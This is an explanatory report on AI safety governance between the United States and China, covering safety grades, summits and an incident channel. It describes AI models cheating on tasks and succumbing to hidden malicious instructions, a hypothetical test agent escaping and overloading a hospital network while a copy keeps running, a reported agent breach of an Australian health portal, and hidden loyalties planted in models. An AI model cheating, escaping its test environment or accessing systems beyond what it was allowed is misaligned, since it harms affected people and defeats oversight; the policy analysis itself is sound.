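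Gray Swan, an American safety company, published a wider comparison in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the most likely to cheat on their tasks. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American model, was the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, and attackers compromised it 94.3 per cent of the time. The closed American models Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 also cheated often, in 62.8 and 50.9 per cent of cases respectively, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of all, 0.8 per cent. Whether a model is open and who developed it seem to matter at least as much as its country of origin. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but it developed some of its benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

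The companies' published policies show a similar pattern. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside reviewers graded nine developers on the American school scale, from A+ to F.

| Company | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C |
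| Meta | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba | C- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba come close to OpenAI and Google on current harms, and do better than Meta and xAI. On safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they would handle severe risks, all three Chinese firms trail the four leading American ones. This is roughly what one would expect if Chinese rules mainly improve the conduct they cover. But Mistral, which is based in the European Union, comes last overall, so strict regulation does not guarantee good safety practice.

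There are reasons to treat these grades with some caution. The reviewers relied largely on public documents, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that does careful work but publishes little would get a poor grade. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and has stricter standards than most governments. Some Chinese firms have started to do more. For example, Concordia AI noted in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department.

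### A result that would settle the question

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of content control, because Chinese and American models also differ in training data, age, ability and openness. China's planned mandatory standard on agent safety could provide a better test. Evaluators would test models from several Chinese developers shortly before and after the standard took effect, and American models of similar ability at the same times. They would need secret questions and skilled attackers, and would need to test both each company's own service and the downloaded weights.

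Suppose the Chinese models resisted 40 per cent of attacks before the standard and 70 per cent afterwards, while the American models went from 80 to 85 per cent. The standard could then account for roughly 25 points of the 30-point improvement, since the American models gained 5 points without it. A gain of that size on weapons and loss of control would be strong evidence that the CAC's methods can work on new dangers. The critics would have the better case if Chinese models refused more plain requests but remained as easy to trick, or if the improvement vanished in downloaded copies. It would also count in favour of the system if the CAC publicly withheld permission from a popular model because it could help build a weapon.

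Such a result would be better evidence for licensing than for censorship. A government can register, test and withdraw models, as many governments do with medicines, without checking their answers about its leaders. Political control would deserve some credit only if the political motive led Beijing to build its licensing system earlier than it otherwise would have. That is plausible, since China's rules on public opinion came first, but it gives other countries no reason to copy those rules.

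### AI that nobody controls and AI that a few people control

The tests would also leave unresolved a deeper disagreement about what "control" means. Christiano and Framework 3.0 warn of an AI system that no human can stop, while China Media Project is worried about one that a small group controls completely. Colville cites the safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who says one catastrophic risk of AI is that it could help authoritarian regimes "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion".

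A model that never deceives its operator, accepts every correction and shuts down when told would pass any test for loss of control. But if the operator were a security ministry looking for everyone likely to join a protest, the model's obedience would make it more dangerous. The experiments by Liu and colleagues give a small present-day example. Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise peaceful support for the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests to express it. The models seem to restrict organising by citizens as such, which is useful to a party that wants no independent organisations.

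The economist Bryan Caplan set out the longer-term danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have tended to soften or fall when a leader died, when officials lost faith, or when people could see that foreigners lived better. Technology that detects disloyalty early could remove some of these weaknesses. With AI, a ruler might also no longer need soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order, a possibility that Abungu and colleagues also raise. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could let an institution preserve its goals for an extremely long time, since software does not age and its goals do not drift. If such a regime ruled the world, its permanence would make it an existential risk even if no one had lost control of an AI system.

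This argument holds only if a regime dominates the world or is safe from every rival. Even a stable dictatorship in one country leaves the rest of humanity free to develop, and its neighbours will have AI too. People have also wrongly predicted that radio or the internet would settle the contest between rulers and citizens, some expecting rulers to win and others citizens. Still, people living under such a government could lose their freedom for generations, which would be a serious harm even if the larger claim is wrong.

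Chinese state media respond that the worrying concentration of power is American. CNA reported that *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, accused Anthropic of using "regulatory monopolies" to preserve Washington's hegemony, and that *China Daily* compared the proposed coordination among AI companies to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. Both papers were defending their government's interests, and neither mentioned the Party's own monopoly on power in the passages CNA quoted. But most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States, and a few companies run by unelected executives own much of it.

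Western researchers make the same point in more detail. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could seize power in a democracy as well. The group could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to its leaders, plant hidden loyalties in models that the army later adopts, or keep the most powerful systems to itself. The plotters could include heads of AI companies, politicians and generals. The separation between AI companies and the military has also weakened. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses but had reversed course by 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

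Defenders of the American companies can point to courts, elections, a free press and competition, none of which constrains the Communist Party in the same way. These checks depend on outsiders knowing what a company has built, which is harder when the company does not release its best models. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators in every frontier company would help. CNA points out that China has not proposed independent monitors of this kind. China relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. These measures can restrain a private company, but they give more power to a state that no outside body can check.

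The two fears about control also push policy in opposite directions. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they can slow down without falling behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, American companies will always have a reason to accelerate, for fear of a Chinese government with superior AI. That makes it more likely that somebody builds a system that no government controls.

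## Whether states with different priorities can agree

Governments that distrust each other and rank AI risks differently have still signed several joint texts since 2023. The most widely signed texts require less of their signatories than the others do, and cover catastrophic risk only briefly. The United States and China have started separate talks on a much shorter list of dangers.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

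Four summits produced declarations between November 2023 and February 2026.

| Summit | Who signed | Main concerns | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, problems of control | None of the governments present |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Help with weapons, systems that evade oversight | China |
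| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Digital divides, market concentration, jobs, energy use | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Unequal access, skills, energy use | No leading AI power |

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned bias and privacy more briefly. Only three signatories were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and only two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile).

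The Seoul summit was the most specific about catastrophic risk. Ministers agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. They named models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. China's government took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

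The ministers had hoped for proposals for common thresholds by the Paris summit, but the declaration contains none. It mostly refers back to the earlier summits on safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign, for different reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

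India organised the New Delhi summit around seven themes, only one of which was safe and trusted AI. The American government signed the summit's commitments this time, which was easy because they were voluntary. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

The later agenda is an improvement for governments that fear exclusion from AI, because it now includes the danger they worry about most. But the safety community lost the only forum where ministers had started to define what makes a model unacceptable. The wider membership was probably not the only cause of this loss, since Brazil, India and Kenya had all accepted the language on catastrophe at Bletchley, and the American government that had supported the Seoul thresholds left office before Paris.

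### American and Chinese officials start to talk

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and no second round followed. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI. They held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, chaired it. Both men also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so they have the authority to make a deal,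 but a trade dispute could easily interrupt the safety talks.

Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their governments described the result differently. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as the White House had announced. The Chinese state news agency's report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), mentioned only a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference has little practical effect as long as both governments mean ordinary AI systems as well as future ones. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would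 have to tell the other.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That could matter for AI too, because an army might detect an escaped agent's activity before any civilian regulator does.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Bessent raised expectations before the next meeting with a speech on 10 November. He said the United States and China would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

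Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

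The next day, Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote of human control in general but did not mention military limits, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

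Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that would have very different effects. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If a commander approved an attack by 200 drones and software then picked each target, the attack would satisfy the second version but arguably not the first. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The nuclear pledge of 2024 covered far fewer decisions, but both governments put it in writing.

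United Daily News reported that officials had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next session of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned. Trump had told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said people had to watch it carefully.

### Levels of response instead of a red line

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning things that would be forbidden outright. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the state security ministry, has instead proposed that China and the United States agree on shared terms for risks and on levels of response.

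There is a good practical case for setting several levels of severity instead of a single red line. Governments can only enforce a red line if they agree on when someone has crossed it, and the science of testing AI is too immature for that. A single line also leaves them few options between ignoring an event and declaring a crisis. With several levels, officials could handle small incidents routinely and learn how the other side works before a serious one. They could also adjust the thresholds as models improve.

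The weakness of levels is that they don't forbid anything. A government could understate the level of its own accident, or keep discussing definitions while its companies build more dangerous systems. The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI avoids part of this problem because it has red lines as well as graded warnings.

American doubts about any agreement begin with verification. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed would rely heavily on tracking AI chips. Washington is trying to keep many of those chips from China, so Beijing has reason to fear that inspectors would also look for smuggled ones.

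People on each side also suspect the other of using AI safety to gain an advantage in the technology race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be nearly as much as the relationship allows. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

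A channel for reporting incidents requires much less trust than a treaty, because a government can warn its rival without opening a laboratory to inspectors. But the channel is useful only if the rival answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### An agent in a hospital network

A hypothetical case shows what the two governments would have to settle before the channel could help. An American company is testing an agent's hacking skills. At 2 a.m. the agent escapes from the test and enters a Chengdu hospital's network, where it overloads the server that holds the operating schedule. Surgeons postpone 40 operations. Chinese engineers can trace the traffic only to rented servers in Virginia. The company does not discover the escape until 5 a.m.

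Washington cannot warn Beijing about the escape unless it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would therefore need domestic systems that make major companies report serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force has told American companies to report incidents, though no specific law backs it. China has had rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, but they mainly concern the operators of affected networks, so in this case Beijing would learn about the hospital but not about the agent.

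The next problem is deciding which incidents warrant a warning. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource could be enough, while Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Washington would call at 5 a.m. under Triolo's rule but might not call at all under Chan's, because only the hospital knows about the postponed operations. The developer usually knows the cause of such an incident and the victim knows the damage, so the developer's government cannot rely on a threshold based on harm alone to decide when to give a warning.

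Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe this was an accident. According to the Straits Times article, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The company's logs would help, since they would show the agent's instructions and when it broke out. But they might also reveal how the company tests its best models, and the hospital's records might expose weaknesses in Chinese networks. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

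Language could make the misunderstanding worse. If an American official calls an intrusion a "safety incident" to convey that nobody ordered it, a Chinese translator would probably write *anquan shijian*, which also means "security incident" and is part of the standard Chinese term for a cyberattack. The official's meaning would then be unclear in the translation. A fixed form with a separate box for intent would be safer than relying on a more careful translation in an emergency.

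The two sides also need to agree on what "stopped" means. The company may have shut down every copy of the agent on its own computers while another copy keeps running on a server in Frankfurt. If the Americans then said the agent was under control, they would be honest but wrong, and the Chinese might see the next attack as proof of bad faith.

Response levels of the kind Liu has in mind could look like this:

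| Level | Trigger | Who talks | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent enters a system in the other country, with no known harm | Technical staff | 24 hours |
| 2 | It disrupts a hospital or similar service, or its developer cannot stop it | Senior officials | 2 hours |
| 3 | It affects nuclear command or threatens several vital services at once | The two leaders | Immediately |

The Chengdu case would start at level 1 and rise to level 2 as soon as China reported the postponed operations or the company found the copy in Frankfurt. Melanie Sisson of Brookings likewise told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach the leaders quickly.

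The case is harder if a criminal group in São Paulo runs an agent on a downloaded Chinese open-weight model, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems in Ohio. The Chinese developer has no logs and may never hear of the attack, and nobody in China did anything unlawful. A channel built on reports from developers would not cover this case, and it would not include Brazil, the country with the best evidence.

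In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such talks would complement the channel, which can only limit the damage after an escape. In the hospital case, the best outcome would have been for the agent to be unable to leave its test environment.

### Forums with more members

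China has presented itself as the advocate of countries that the American approach excludes. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative combines concerns from all three sets of priorities. It calls for AI to stay under human control, opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, and states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, a clear reference to American export controls.

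In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Its aims would include helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. For a government without computers or specialists, this help would be more useful than another declaration on frontier risk. But the organization could also deepen dependence on Chinese models, and China would have considerable influence over it even though it is meant to represent everyone.

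The United States and China were initially able to agree at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI for development in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity that July. Each government co-sponsored the other's text. Both resolutions left out military AI and imposed no duties on developers.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. That consensus ended in February 2026, when 117 countries voted to approve the panel's 40 experts and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats argued that AI governance was not the UN's business. China and most of America's European allies supported the panel.

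The panel can have at most two members of any nationality, and its membership is meant to be balanced across regions. The United States and China therefore have only two members each, a tenth of the seats between them, although their institutions produce most of the world's notable AI models. All 193 UN members can take part in the Global Dialogue, including 54 African states and 33 from Latin America and the Caribbean. The UN planned the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

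The UN has the widest membership of these forums, and its scientific panel on AI now lets experts from Africa, Asia and Latin America help decide what counts as evidence of risk. This partly answers the complaint that people in rich countries define AI safety. But the panel cannot inspect companies or recommend particular policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. The UN also has little power over the most important AI companies.

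### Whether a bilateral deal helps the Global South

Most of the computing power for advanced AI is in the United States and China. If an agreement between the two governments prevented their companies from losing control of a dangerous system, people in Kenya and Brazil would benefit as much as Americans, without paying for the negotiations. Abungu and colleagues argue that the Global South would suffer from a catastrophe it did not cause, which gives them good reason to want such an agreement.

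But the channel carries warnings only between Washington and Beijing. In one of the incidents that motivated it, an OpenAI agent breached a third country's system, an Australian government health data portal. Australia has close ties to American intelligence and could expect to learn the details. A ministry in Dhaka or Kampala could not count on that, and would probably have fewer engineers to detect an intrusion itself. The two powers could reduce this disadvantage with little effort by promising to warn any affected country, or by sending the UN a short notice of each incident.

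The agenda is also narrower than what officials and scholars in the Global South have asked for. Bessent and He could exchange testing methods without including any tests in Swahili or Bengali, and nobody has proposed that they discuss automated lending or the price of computing power. The American chip rules of 16 November also affect other countries. For example, a Malaysian data centre that rents computers to Chinese companies could lose customers because of a dispute in which the Malaysian government has no say.

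A bilateral deal therefore helps these countries on catastrophic risk but leaves them out on most other matters. It would do serious damage only if the two powers treated it as a substitute for the wider forums. The Trump administration already comes close to this, since it talks to Beijing but voted against the UN's panel.

### Where the orderings overlap and where they clash

Governments can cooperate on a danger they all fear without agreeing on which danger is worst. The American and Chinese governments, and many governments in the Global South, have their own reasons to prevent certain events.

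| Issue | Shared interest | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI cyberattacks on civilian services | Every country has hospitals, banks and power grids to protect | Both powers spy on each other's networks |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | An epidemic or terrorist attack could cross any border | Detailed tests can reveal dangerous knowledge |
| Rogue agents | No government wants software on its networks that nobody can stop | Companies and states may hide embarrassing incidents |
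| Military AI | An accidental war would harm both sides | No agreed limits and no way to check them |
| Political speech | Some shared concern about deepfakes and fraud | China counts criticism of the Party as a threat |
| Export controls | None on the controls themselves | Washington treats them as protection, and Beijing as a danger |

Rogue agents are probably the easiest subject for states to agree on. Framework 3.0 lists them among the defects of today's models, the White House accord commits American companies to preventing their models from hacking, and weak networks in poorer countries would be easy targets. An agent's accidental escape would also embarrass a government less than an attack by its own hackers.

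Agreement between the United States and China on cyberattacks in general is harder, because each government would like to outlaw the other's operations and keep its own. Chen Yixin warns that advanced American models threaten Chinese infrastructure, and Bessent says that attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments could still protect particular targets, such as hospitals, without agreeing about espionage. They could also compare how well their safeguards on weapons work while keeping the test questions secret.

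The United States and China would struggle to agree on almost any joint text that covered speech. If its definition of "harmful output" included subversion, American officials would be helping to enforce Chinese censorship, but many Chinese officials would consider a definition without it incomplete. Negotiators can avoid the problem by listing physical and economic effects instead of types of content. They would then have to leave election deepfakes to national law, although these are a concern in Kenya, Brazil and India.

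The United States and China cannot easily leave export controls out of an agreement. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead, so for him the chip rules are part of safety. Framework 3.0 lists the same rules as a risk, and Eric Xu of Huawei wants China to catch up first. Each side could sincerely want to prevent a loss of control and still regard the other's preferred remedy as a threat. Chinese officials have threatened countermeasures against the November rules, and the trade truce between the two countries faces a deadline in January 2027.
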